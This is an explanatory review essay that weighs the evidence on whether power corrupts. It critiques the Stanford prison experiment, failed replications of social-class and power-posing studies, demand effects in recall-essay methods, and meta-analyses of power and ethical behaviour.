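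All seven studies supported the researchers' hypothesis, which is a reason for doubt because seven successes in a row are unlikely with samples this small, even if the effect exists. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) cites a calculation by Francis that put the probability of such a run at 0.02. Francis suspected that unsuccessful results had gone unreported (publication bias). Piff, Keltner and their co-authors replied that such calculations are faulty when they rely on the observed results of only a few studies.

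Larger replications have since failed to reproduce those findings. In the seventh study, 90 people listed either benefits of greed or ordinary daily activities, then rated how likely they were to do things such as steal cash or overcharge customers. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated this study four times with more than 900 people in total. Class made no significant difference in three of the replications, and in the other, higher-class people reported less willingness to behave unethically.

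In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) repeated the fifth study as part of a project with 33,536 participants. They first invited the original researchers to review their plans. Participants imagined negotiating a salary with a job candidate and said whether they would hide that the job would soon disappear. In the United States, France and India, higher-class people were slightly less likely to deceive the candidate but reported feeling more entitled. In Switzerland, there was no significant difference in deception, and higher-class people did not report feeling more entitled. Keltner may therefore be right that privilege goes with a feeling of entitlement, even if it does not lead to more deception.

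Korndörfer and colleagues studied generosity rather than cheating, using eight analyses of large surveys. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help others, and they gave a larger share of their income. Earlier figures seemed to show the opposite because they left out households that gave nothing. Among American households that donated in 2007, the poorest gave 4.3 per cent of their income and the richest 2.1 per cent. If, for example, one in five poor households and three in five rich ones donated, the average across all households would be about 0.9 per cent for the poor and 1.3 per cent for the rich.

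Other evidence on honesty is mixed. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes a Dutch field experiment that found no difference between rich and poor, and a study in which schoolchildren from higher-class families cheated more. None of these replications repeated the observations of drivers.

### Wealth is not power

Even if every result from 2012 had held up, the results would provide little evidence about power over others. The driver of an expensive car may be a retired dentist with no staff, while a supervisor on modest pay may decide which of forty warehouse workers get shifts. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a well-paid lawyer with a prestigious job but little power in her firm. Money mainly gives people personal control, and Cislak and colleagues found that personal control was associated with less aggression after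 they adjusted for power over others.

Keltner moves easily between power and wealth, speaking of "high power, wealthier people" who shoplift. His interviewer, Paul Solman, had played a rigged game of Monopoly in which he collected $200 for passing "Go" while his opponent collected $100, and described himself as "the more powerful person". Solman was richer, but he couldn't give his opponent orders or decide what the opponent earned.

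For the same reason, the failed replications remove some of the evidence for the second half of the paradox but do not refute it. Batruch and colleagues included a sense-of-power questionnaire among their nine measures of class, and most of their conclusions were similar whichever measure they used. But the questionnaire measures how powerful people feel, and they can feel powerful without controlling anyone's pay or work.

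Some of Keltner's other evidence does concern power at work, such as his claim that people in positions of power commit about three in four acts of rudeness in organisations. The results on careers make it less likely that these people rose because they were rude. But their subordinates may be just as tempted to be rude, and may hold back because they could lose their jobs.

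## What does the Stanford prison experiment still show?

Studies of rude managers cannot show that power made them rude, because nobody chose the managers at random. In August 1971, the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned power at random, and much more of it than most managers have. His Stanford prison experiment is probably the best-known evidence that power can make ordinary people cruel. By 2007 he was using it to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*.

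*A Study of Prisoners and Guards in a Simulated Prison* (Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, 1973) describes how the Stanford prison experiment worked. A newspaper advertisement offered male volunteers $15 a day for a study of prison life, and 75 replied. The researchers picked the 24 who seemed most stable, mature and law-abiding, then randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Two reserve prisoners never took part and one reserve guard withdrew, which left 10 prisoners and 11 guards. The prisoners lived day and night in a basement corridor of the psychology building. The guards worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and went home between shifts.

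Police officers arrested the prisoners at their homes. On arrival the prisoners had to strip and then wear smocks without underwear, a chain on one ankle and a cap made from a nylon stocking. Guards called them by number. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons, but the researchers forbade them to hit anyone.

The prisoners rebelled on the second day, and after putting the rebellion down, several guards became much harsher. They began to treat sleep, meals and trips to the toilet as privileges. Roll calls had taken ten minutes at first, but some later lasted several hours. The researchers released five prisoners early, four of them in severe distress. Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks, and most of the guards seemed sorry to stop.

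Haney and his co-authors concluded that the guards' aggression had become a "natural" result of wearing the uniform and "asserting the power inherent in that role". At first the guards were reacting to resistance, but their aggression increased daily even after most prisoners had stopped resisting. This resembles the sequence Kipnis described, in which successful orders lead to contempt and then to more orders. Kipnis also predicted that power holders would come to think more highly of themselves, but the guards' opinions of themselves fell during the study.

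### How many of the guards were cruel?

Zimbardo wrote in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, a reply to his critics, that one or two guards on each shift became progressively meaner. With three shifts of three, that is three to six of the nine guards on duty. Others were strict but fair, and a few rarely used their power. None of the kinder guards stepped in to stop the cruel ones.

All nine guards had the same uniform, batons and authority, so the role alone can't have made a guard cruel. But it may have kept guards who weren't cruel themselves from objecting. Haney and colleagues noticed that the most hostile guard on each shift tended to take charge, and that guards saw any lack of toughness as weakness.

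The most notorious guard was David Eshelman, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne". On the fifth night he ordered prisoners to simulate sex with each other while the guards on his shift laughed. Eshelman later said he had modelled his part on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke* because he wanted to be a realistic guard. Zimbardo replied that Eshelman's behaviour went far beyond playing a tough guard, and that Eshelman had also said he came to think of himself as a "puppeteer".

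When the researchers asked the guards why they had kept harassing people who were breaking down, most said, as Eshelman did, that they were only playing the role, though none doubted that the distress was real. This is a poor excuse, since the prisoners suffered either way, but it matters for whether power changed the guards. A man who copies a film character for a week because he thinks a study needs it has behaved cruelly, but he has not necessarily become a crueller person. The guards spent sixteen hours a day away from the prison, and a real change might have shown in how they treated their friends and families, but the researchers measured only behaviour in the prison and what the participants said about themselves.

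### What the experimenters told the guards

The 1973 report says that the researchers gave the guards only minimal guidelines, so that their behaviour would reflect genuine reactions to the prison. Thibault Le Texier checked this against the study's archive and interviewed about half of the participants. His book *Investigating the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2024; first published in French in 2018) concludes that the experimenters trained and supervised the guards, wrote their schedule and rules, and led them to believe that they were not subjects of the study.

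Much of the evidence appears in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019). The day before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom and "a sense of fear to some degree", and that the prisoners would have no privacy or freedom of action. David Jaffe, an undergraduate who played the prison's warden, then briefed the guards for five or six hours and told them to give prisoners orders rather than make requests. When one guard worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause problems, Jaffe answered that the researchers could get prisoners to a health centre very quickly.

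Jaffe had already run a mock prison. The 1973 report credits the Stanford prison's 17 rules to the guards and the warden together, but Jaffe had written 11 of them for his earlier prison, and the other six were mostly adaptations. Several of the punishments also came from there. If guards took much of their harsh regime from a template, the regime is poor evidence of what people invent when they gain power. In *The SPE Remains Debunked*, Le Texier (2020) complains that Zimbardo's published responses never mention this student experiment. *American Psychologist* rejected the paper, partly because the editors thought it added little and was not collegial enough.

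Complete recordings cover less than a tenth of the study, so researchers can't check most of what the guards did unprompted. One meeting that survives in full is between Jaffe and a guard who had been hanging back, whom the archive's users call Guard 7. Guard 7 said that he was "not too tough", and that if it were up to him he would do nothing and let things cool off. Jaffe told him that every guard had to be a "tough guard" and that if the guards fell apart, so would the experiment. He also appealed to Guard 7's conscience, saying that the study would help reform prisons by showing the public what they do to people, but only if its guards behaved like real ones.

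Other guards also came under this kind of pressure. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) reports that Zimbardo's assistant reprimanded several guards for showing too little dominance. Another man dropped out after the orientation meeting because he expected "too much harassment". He was probably the reserve guard who, according to the 1973 report, withdrew just before the experiment began. If so, the briefing also drove away one of the people least likely to abuse the prisoners.

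### Were the guards doing what the experimenters wanted?

Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment that tell participants what the researcher hopes to see. Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi argued in 1975 that such cues, along with familiar stereotypes of guards and prisoners, could explain the results. Several guards have since described something similar. One wrote that he felt the experiment was important and that acting like a guard was part of finding out how people react to oppression. Another told the researchers that the guards were "kind of like the employees". A third took Zimbardo's failure to stop the harassment as permission. A commentary published by the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning argues that the important role was that of experimenter's assistant rather than guard.

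Haney and colleagues accepted in 1973 that demand characteristics had some influence, but pointed to what guards did when they thought nobody was watching. Participants' later accounts suggested that guards often harassed prisoners more when out of range of the recording equipment. One guard kept a prisoner in the solitary confinement closet all night and tried to hide this from the experimenters, whom the guards considered too soft. *Statement by Craig Haney* (2018) adds that some guards resisted when Haney told them to treat the prisoners more humanely.

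These incidents are hard, though not impossible, to explain as obedience. Haney and Jaffe gave the guards different messages, so a guard who ignored one could still have been following the other. The guards also believed the study was mainly about the prisoners. A guard who thought his job was to make the prison feel real might have harassed a prisoner off camera for the same reason as on camera. The hidden night in solitary is the hardest to explain this way, because a guard who wanted to please the researchers had no reason to deceive them.

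In his defence, Zimbardo also says that Jaffe's request was mild compared with the pressure that real prison officers face, and that nobody told the guards to be brutal. He argues that because some guards stayed kind throughout, the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative. But if the kind guards show that the instructions did not force anyone to be cruel, they also show that the role did not, which counts against his original conclusion.

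Haslam and his co-authors offer a different explanation, which they call identity leadership. On this view, people harm others when a leader persuades them that they belong to the same group, that the group has a noble cause and that the cause requires harm. Haslam and his co-authors counted 57 uses of "we", "us" and "our" in Jaffe's conversation with Guard 7, about one in every 30 words. Winning candidates in Australian elections have used such words about once in every 79 words.

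This explanation implies a different motive for the guards than demand characteristics do. A participant responding to demand characteristics may only want to give the researcher a usable result, whereas a committed follower believes in the cause and looks for new ways to serve it. Commitment could explain why some guards were so inventive. One of them later praised Jaffe for giving the guards "very good sado-creative ideas".

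But the evidence that leadership caused the cruelty is thin. Jaffe's meeting with Guard 7 is the best record of his methods, and Guard 7 never became cruel. Haslam and colleagues accept that with so few guards and no experimental control, they cannot rule out that the guards would have been cruel anyway. In 1971, nobody recorded how strongly each guard believed in the project. Evidence that the most committed guards were also the cruellest would have supported the theory much better than a count of pronouns.

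### Who volunteers for a study of prison life?

The guards may also have been less ordinary than they seemed. *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a draft of an article Carnahan and McFarland published in 2007, describes a test of this in Kentucky and Tennessee. They placed an advertisement almost identical to Zimbardo's in three university newspapers, raising the pay to $70 a day to allow for inflation. In three others, they ran the same advertisement without the words "of prison life".

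Men who replied to the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and the wish for some groups to dominate others. They scored lower on empathy and altruism. Nobody had any power when they answered the questions, so power cannot explain the differences.

The design has two weaknesses. Carnahan and McFarland assigned the advertisements to sets of universities, not to individual students, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the universities. The volunteers also filled in the questionnaires when they applied, so some may have tried to look tough to get into a prison study. The published version, *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), calls the implications for Zimbardo's study "a matter of conjecture".

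Self-selection can't explain why the guards behaved differently from the prisoners, because both groups had answered the same advertisement and were randomly assigned to their roles. But it could explain why so many guards were harsh. Carnahan and McFarland suggest that people with similar characters may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse" (quoted in The Psychologist). After criticism from Haney and Zimbardo, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) maintained in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that the prison experiment takes too little account of who enters a situation.

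Zimbardo's team gave the participants personality tests, and the scores did not predict how harshly the guards behaved. This is weak evidence that personality was unimportant, because with only 11 guards a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and correlations between personality and behaviour are rarely that strong.

If the volunteers were unusually aggressive, the experiment would fit the idea that power strengthens tendencies people already have. It would then be weaker evidence of what power does to someone who never wanted it.

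### Guards who did not want to use their power

Reicher and Haslam ran another mock prison, which the BBC broadcast in May 2002, and published their results in 2006. They banned violence, as Zimbardo had, but did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards showed no inclination to treat the prisoners cruelly. By Zimbardo's account, the prisoners came to dominate them. The guards grew stressed and depressed and complained of being bullied, and several quit. Philip Bimpson, who led the prisoners' rebellion, told Zimbardo that the prisoners had won because they organised themselves faster, while the guards never agreed on a set of rules.

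Zimbardo does not accept the BBC study as a replication. The participants wore microphones and knew that their families and colleagues would see them on television, which gave them a good reason not to bully anyone. The researchers also made regular announcements, tested the participants every day and let prisoners compete to become guards, so a guard might hesitate to humiliate someone who could soon be a colleague. These are reasonable objections to any claim that guards are naturally kind, but they are a weaker defence of the claim that the role by itself produces cruelty, because the BBC guards had the role too.

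The BBC study doesn't contradict Kipnis either, because its guards had structural power but hardly managed to use it. They were rarely obeyed, and Kipnis thought being obeyed is what changes a powerholder.

A 1979 experiment by Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams at the University of New South Wales is more informative than either of the famous ones, because it compared several mock prisons. The researchers told some guards to take an authoritarian approach and others a democratic or participatory one. According to Haslam and his co-authors, only the authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like that at Stanford. Zimbardo cites the experiment to support his own view, because Lovibond and his colleagues concluded that hostility came mainly from the prison regime and not from the people in it.

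Both readings fit the results, but they lead to different conclusions about power. Every guard in the experiment had authority over prisoners. If authority alone had been enough to produce cruelty, the democratic and participatory prisons should have turned hostile too. The regime mattered, and the guards' instructions were a large part of it.

### Was it power that changed the guards?

Zimbardo and his critics now agree on more than their public arguments suggest. In September 2018 they signed a joint letter, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018). They described the Stanford and BBC studies as "one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments", and attributed the behaviour in both to many causes, including roles, leadership, group pressure and individual differences. They said they had no definitive evidence of fraud by any of the signatories.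 In a separate statement that year, Haney wrote that the Stanford experiment alone did not "prove" its lessons about power, although he had seen similar abuses develop in real prisons.

The experiment has a basic flaw as a test of whether power corrupts, because it had no comparison group without power. Better records would not fix this. To show that control over prisoners made the guards cruel, Zimbardo would have needed other young men with the same uniforms, briefing and sense of an important cause, but nobody to command. The prisoners could not serve as this group, because they had lost almost all control over their own lives.

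The study also had only one prison, and its guards copied each other, so their behaviour does not count as 11 independent observations. One guard with a different personality on the night shift might have changed the whole result.

The prisoners' behaviour makes it even harder to isolate the effect of control. Their rebellion gave the guards a reason to feel threatened, and by Zimbardo's account one guard called them dangerous afterwards. Some prisoners then broke down in front of the guards. The guards may have been reacting to a threat, or getting used to seeing people suffer, as well as responding to their control over the prisoners.

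## Do the findings replicate, and is high power the cause?

Most laboratory studies of power are much milder than the Stanford prison experiment, but many share two of its faults. Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to see, which casts doubt on whether the effects are real. Many studies also have no neutral group, so even a real effect could come from lacking power instead of having it.

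### Where the recall essay comes from

The recall essay, the most common way of making people feel powerful, comes from Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee's *From Power to Action* (2003). They gave students 19 lines to describe a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and how it felt.

In one experiment, 66 students wrote one of these essays and then went alone into a room where a fan was blowing at their chair. The researchers had to exclude a few students. Of the rest, 18 of the 26 who had recalled having power moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 14 of the 33 who had recalled lacking it. Few people would suspect that the fan was part of the study, and none of the students said afterwards that they had connected it with the essay.

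However, the essay may not have produced the difference by itself. To reinforce the essay, the researchers had the high-power group divide lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the low-power group predicted how a powerful person would divide them. The experiment also had no neutral group.

Another of their experiments did have a control group, but used roles instead of essays. Participants who were about to manage others in building a Lego model first played a hand of blackjack on a computer. Twelve of the 13 managers took another card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates and about the same proportion of the 17 people with no role. This suggests that having power made people bolder, not that lacking it made them cautious.

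All three comparisons, two with blackjack and one with the fan, had p-values of about 0.04. When an effect is real and the experiments are large enough to detect it, most p-values should be well below 0.05, so three results this close to the threshold are weak evidence.

Even if the results are right, they show that power leads people to act, not that it corrupts them. In a third experiment, people who had recalled having power were more likely to act on a shared fund, whether by taking from it or giving to it.

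### Do participants act the part?

Sturm and Antonakis argue that the recall essay gives participants cues about how to behave. Suppose one person writes about being in charge and another writes about what they did yesterday. Both then say whether they would keep money they could share. The first person has probably guessed that the study is about power, and knows how powerful people are supposed to act. They may give a selfish answer because it fits what they wrote, while the second person has no such reason to.

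A selfish answer to a hypothetical question also costs nothing, which is why Sturm and Antonakis prefer games with real money.

In *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021), Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues tested this criticism with 1,632 people online. Some wrote recall essays. Others became "allocators", who divided five lottery tickets among five strangers and could not keep any, or "observers", who could only watch. The instructions never mentioned power. Before the main task, some participants also had to say how powerful they felt, a common way of checking that an experiment has worked.

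Both the essay and the question about feeling powerful made participants more likely to guess the hypothesis. In an earlier test with 606 people, 44 per cent of the essay writers realised that the study was about power or control, compared with 15 per cent of the allocators and observers.

The researchers then measured risk-taking with a questionnaire and two tasks that affected participants' earnings. People with power described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but they took no more risks in the tasks. Participants may have described themselves as they thought powerful people should be, or the questionnaire and the tasks may measure different things.

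The allocators' power was real but tiny. Each ticket gave a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so an allocator controlled prizes worth 50 cents on average. So little power may not affect people the way deciding someone's salary does. Because the study measured risk-taking, it also leaves open whether the same problem affects studies of compassion or cheating.

Researchers who use the recall essay have defended it. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. A student who struggles to think of a time they were in charge may not feel powerful.

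Schaerer and colleagues allowed for this possibility in their experiments on bosses, equals and subordinates. They admitted people to their first sample of 900 only if they had been a superior, a subordinate and a peer at work. Those who wrote about a subordinate felt 0.71 standard deviations more powerful than those who wrote about an equal. In a second sample of 900, without this screening, the difference was only 0.25 standard deviations. The gap between the samples is what Lammers and colleagues would predict, but something else may explain it, since the samples came from different websites.

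This defence is less convincing for the failed Many Labs 3 replication on perspective-taking. Longer essays were not associated with a larger effect in that study, although a long essay does not necessarily mean that the memory came easily.

### Power words and power poses

Sturm and Antonakis think that word puzzles may be better than recall essays, because participants who do not notice the reference to power cannot act on it. But subtle priming has a poor record. Of 70 close replications of priming studies, only 12 succeeded, and all 12 had at least one of the original researchers on the team. This is a reason to distrust word puzzles about power until someone tests them in a large experiment, but it does not prove that they have no effect, because few of the studies were about power.

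Power's effect on motor skill, which seemed easy to measure, also shrank in larger studies. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that making people feel powerful improved their golf putting by 0.71 standard deviations and their dart throwing by 0.73. Later experiments with 603 people found an average improvement of 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

Power posing has the worst replication record. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap had 42 people hold either expansive or cramped postures for a couple of minutes. They reported that expansive postures raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. In 2015, Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found no effect on hormones or gambling, though participants did say they felt more powerful. A group of preregistered studies, in which researchers committed to a plan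 before collecting data, produced much the same pattern in 2017. Carney had announced in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real.

The published averages gave no sign that power posing would fail. In experiments published by early 2015, physical methods such as postures had an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for power words, 0.49 for roles and 0.43 for memories. These differences are too small to rank the methods reliably.

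### Is it having power or lacking it?

Suppose people with high power score 4 out of 10 on a test of compassion and people with low power score 6. We need the neutral group's score to tell which condition caused the difference. A neutral score of 6 would show that having power reduced compassion, while a neutral score of 4 would show that lacking power increased it.

The neutral group might instead score 5, which suggests that each condition accounts for half of the gap. But a small experiment cannot establish this. With 30 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups is about one point, so high power could have caused the whole gap or none of it.

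Schaerer and colleagues reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles to see how often researchers had included the groups they needed:

| Groups compared | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| High power and low power | 257 |
| High power, neutral and low power | 68 |
| High power and neutral | 71 |
| Low power and neutral | 3 |

Nearly two-thirds of the studies therefore had no neutral group. Among those whose discussion could be classified, 52.5 per cent attributed the difference to high power and 6.2 per cent to low power, but a study without a neutral group cannot support either conclusion. The researchers may still have been right, since these figures measure only how often they credited high power without good evidence.

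The two samples of 900 provide more direct evidence about one kind of behaviour. Instead of completing the objectification questionnaire, half of the participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to speak first in meetings with the person they had described.

| Person described | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 5.74 | 5.43 |
| Equal | 5.25 | 5.13 |
| Boss | 4.24 | 4.50 |

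High power did make a difference, since people were more willing to speak first with a subordinate than with an equal. But about two-thirds of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from people holding back in front of a boss. Without the middle row, researchers could easily have reported that power makes people outspoken and missed the larger effect, which was that lacking power made them quiet.

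Across the field, high power seems to matter somewhat more than low power. In published experiments with high-power, low-power and neutral groups, the high-power group differed from the neutral group by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, and the low-power group by 0.23. Both figures are probably too high, because they ignore the direction of each effect, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Researchers may also have chosen to study outcomes they expected high power to affect.

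*Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) concluded that studies without a low-power group overestimate the effect of high power. The average effect size was 0.51 in those studies, compared with 0.37 in studies with high-power, low-power and control groups. The p-values from studies without a low-power group also failed a test for selective reporting, which checks whether significant p-values cluster well below 0.05, as they should if the effects are real. Studies with all three groups passed, as did those that compared only high power with low power. But without a control group, a study can't show whether high or low power caused the difference.

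### What counts as neutral?

A neutral group is useful only if its members feel neither powerful nor powerless. Khademi and colleagues checked this in a preliminary test in which 292 people rated how powerful they felt from 1 to 7.

| Method | High power | Neutral | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall essay | 5.16 | 3.94 | 2.56 |
| Dividing lottery tickets | 5.38 | 2.71 | 2.88 |

The neutral essay, about a trip to the grocery store, worked well as a control. Its writers felt roughly halfway between the people who recalled having power and those who recalled lacking it. The observers in the lottery study, however, felt no more powerful than the people waiting to receive tickets, so watching someone else make all the decisions is apparently not a neutral experience. A study that compared allocators with observers could therefore mistake an effect of feeling powerless for an effect of power.

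The right comparison also depends on the practical question. A junior clerk who becomes head of the office moves from low power to high power, so the difference between those two groups is relevant to how the clerk might change. For someone promoted from a team of equals, only the difference between the high-power and neutral groups is relevant. Many studies compare high power with low power but describe the result as if they had compared high power with neutral.

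### The Stapel fraud

Some doubts about the literature concern honesty rather than method. In 2011 the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to inventing data, and investigators later found fraud in 55 of his publications. He had also co-written several well-known papers on power with Joris Lammers.

Two of the most cited papers survived the fraud investigation and have not been retracted, though this does not show that their findings are correct. In one, written with Galinsky, powerful people held others to stricter moral standards than they followed themselves. The other is the 2009 paper with Janka Stoker on power and stereotyping, which a later study replicated only in part. Most of the papers that journals did retract were about other subjects, such as emotion and social comparison.

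### What the reviews of the whole field show

Even honest and careful experiments may not test Kipnis's question of how people see those they command. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies from 145 articles on how power affects people's attitudes and behaviour towards others. About 61 per cent specified the participant's power but not the other person's. Participants might, for example, judge the emotions of a stranger in a photograph. Only 112 studies, about a third, looked at how a powerful person treated someone with less power.

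Studies of how powerful people treat each other were even rarer. Feenstra and colleagues found four, and only one could compare how powerful people treated each other with how they treated powerless people. It divided 117 participants among 18 conditions, with six or seven in each, which is far too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Researchers therefore can't say whether a powerful person who looks down on subordinates also looks down on other powerful people.

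Meta-analyses of how powerful people behave have mixed results. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. This is some of the broadest evidence that power and unethical behaviour are correlated, but it does not show which came first.

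The meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues found no significant overall effect on helpfulness. It is better suited to showing cause because it covered only studies that briefly made people feel powerful or powerless. Published and unpublished results did not differ significantly. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the lack of an overall effect, because journals tend to prefer striking results, which would normally push an average away from zero. The bias could still have distorted individual results in either direction.

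The contrast between power and status is also unsettled. Zhang and Wei's results suggest that power is morally riskier than status. However, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* found that power did more than status to encourage prosocial behaviour (acts that benefit others). That paper focused on acts that do not raise the person's own status.

These results need not contradict each other. Someone who feels free to act may be quicker both to break a rule and to help a stranger. Similarly, the students who recalled having power were more likely both to take from a shared fund and to give to it. If so, power could increase unethical behaviour without reducing kindness overall. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of behaviour in the same people, with real money at stake and a neutral group.

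### How strong is the evidence for each finding?

The table ranks the main findings so far, from the best supported to the least.

| Finding | Strength of evidence | Main reason | Is high power the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with power act more readily | Strong | Two samples of 900, one preregistered, and a large meta-analysis | Partly; lacking power also holds people back |
| People see those above or below them at work as more useful than equals | Strong | Three samples, one preregistered | No; employees do this as much as bosses |
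| Powerholders rate others' work lower | Moderate | Georgesen and Harris's meta-analysis, though results depend heavily on method | Unclear; Kipnis had no neutral group |
| Power goes with unethical behaviour | Moderate | 132 samples combined | Unclear; unethical people may seek power |
| People who feel powerful feel less compassion | Weak | A study of 118 students that did not assign power | Not shown; a later experiment with 265 people found no effect |
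| Power weakens the brain's response to other people's movements | Weak | One experiment, with no direct replication | Unclear |
| Power makes people less helpful | Mostly negative | An average effect near zero across 106 results | Apparently not in general |
| Recalling power weakens perspective-taking | Failed to replicate | No effect among 2,969 people | No sign of it |
| Power poses change hormones and risk-taking | Failed to replicate | No effect among 200 people or in later preregistered studies | No sign of it |

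## When does power not corrupt?

The average effect of power on helpfulness is near zero. This could mean that power doesn't change how people treat others, or that it makes some people kinder and others more selfish, and the changes cancel out. In the second case, power's effect on someone depends on what they were already inclined to do.

The psychologist Ana Guinote has developed this idea most fully. Only some of a person's values, habits and goals are active at any moment, and Guinote (2017) calls these the "active self" in *How Power Affects People*. Strong values and the duties of a job are active most of the time, while hunger or a deadline is active only temporarily. Power leads people to put more energy into whatever is active and to neglect the rest. In one of Guinote's experiments, hungry participants with power ate more in a tasting task than hungry participants without it. In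 another, participants described either a working day or a social day and then read information about both work and social life. Those with power paid more attention to the kind that matched the day they had described.

Suppose an honest clerk and a dishonest clerk each become head of an office with a cash box. If power makes people worse, both should become more likely to steal, but if it amplifies their existing traits, the dishonest clerk should steal more and the honest one should guard the box more carefully. Sabey had the same idea in mind when comparing power to caffeine.

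In practice the two views often predict the same thing, because most people are somewhat biased in their own favour. If power amplifies this bias, most people will become more selfish. Guinote agrees that power tends to increase corruption, and cites a study in which high-ranking five-year-olds gave fewer stickers to a child in need, even when the researchers had assigned the rank. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to measure people's inclinations before giving them power, then see whether considerate and selfish people change in opposite directions.

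### Communal people and moral people

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared people with a communal orientation, who help others according to need, to people with an exchange orientation, who expect a fair return for what they give. The researchers predicted that power would remind communally oriented people of their responsibilities and exchange-oriented people of their own interests.

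Researchers have tested whether power affects communal and exchange-minded people differently, using words related to power and cues in the room, such as a professor's chair. In one study, participants chose some tasks to do themselves and left the rest for another person. After a power cue, communal people took on more of the work, while exchange-minded people left more of it to the other person. But the chair gave no one real power, since participants could divide the tasks as they liked wherever they sat. The study shows how the idea of power can affect behavior, and it relies on subtle priming, whose effects have often failed to replicate.

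In 2012, DeCelles and colleagues studied moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Participants wrote about either a time they had power or an ordinary day, then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a person's chance of winning a lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. People who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of their moral identity. Among those who wrote about having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one took about 5.5.

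The two changes are about the same size, so a researcher who had ignored moral identity would have concluded that power had no effect. The amplifier view predicts this pattern, but amplification should enlarge an existing difference, and moral identity made no difference among people who had written about an ordinary day. Perhaps power brings out differences that people normally keep in check. The recall essay may also have revealed the study's purpose, and people who pride themselves on being moral may have been especially keen to show that they wouldn't abuse power.

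Guinote also cites a study of 73 organisations in which chief executives who scored higher on social responsibility led more ethically. The study shows that powerful people differ, but not that power widened their differences, because it did not measure how strongly social responsibility predicts ethical conduct among people without power.

### Power without respect

A person's position can also affect which motives are active. Some jobs, such as a government clerk's, carry power but little respect. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) tested whether this combination leads people to demean others. They told 213 students that each would work for a virtual consulting firm with a fellow student they would never meet. Some students became "idea producers", a role that other students supposedly admired. The rest became "workers", who did menial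 jobs such as checking for typos and were supposedly looked down on by other students.

Each student then chose what their partner had to do to qualify for a $50 prize draw. Five of the ten tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog three times or saying "I am filthy" five times. The others were milder, such as telling a joke. Students with low power knew that their partner could remove them from the draw in return, while students with high power ran no such risk.

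High-power workers chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for high-power idea producers, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Status made no significant difference among low-power students. High-power idea producers were no more demeaning than low-power students, so freedom from retaliation was not enough to make people cruel.

Fast and colleagues suggest that lacking respect hurts, and that power frees people to act on the hurt. But they did not measure how hurt or resentful the students felt. The pairing of roles could also explain the results. Workers chose tasks for a partner whose role people admired more than their own, while idea producers chose for someone in a less admired role. The workers may have wanted to humble someone of higher status, and might have been kinder to another worker.

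The researchers suspect that agreeable people, or people with a chance of promotion, would behave better even in low-status jobs. They also suggest that the guards in the Stanford prison experiment mistreated prisoners because they did not feel respected. That is possible but untested, since nobody varied the guards' status.

### Does power make people feel responsible?

Many people in charge of others worry about letting them down. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, argues that this worry is a normal result of real power. A manager who controls budgets and jobs will usually feel powerful, but will also keep meeting people who depend on the manager's decisions, such as an employee who asks for time off to care for a sick relative. Noticing this dependence makes the manager feel responsible, and therefore pay more attention to what employees need.

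Tost supports this with a 2008 study by Handgraaf and colleagues, who varied how much recipients could do about a low offer of money. People offered less to recipients who had less power, but they became more generous when recipients had no power at all. Handgraaf and colleagues concluded that the recipients' complete dependence had made people feel responsible for them.

If Tost is right, the usual laboratory methods make power look more harmful than it is. Word puzzles about power don't remind participants of anyone who depends on them. The recall essay, which focuses on controlling others, may make them think of a contest instead of a duty. The same criticism applies to experiments with unseen workers, such as Kipnis's. Tost makes predictions in the paper but does not test them.

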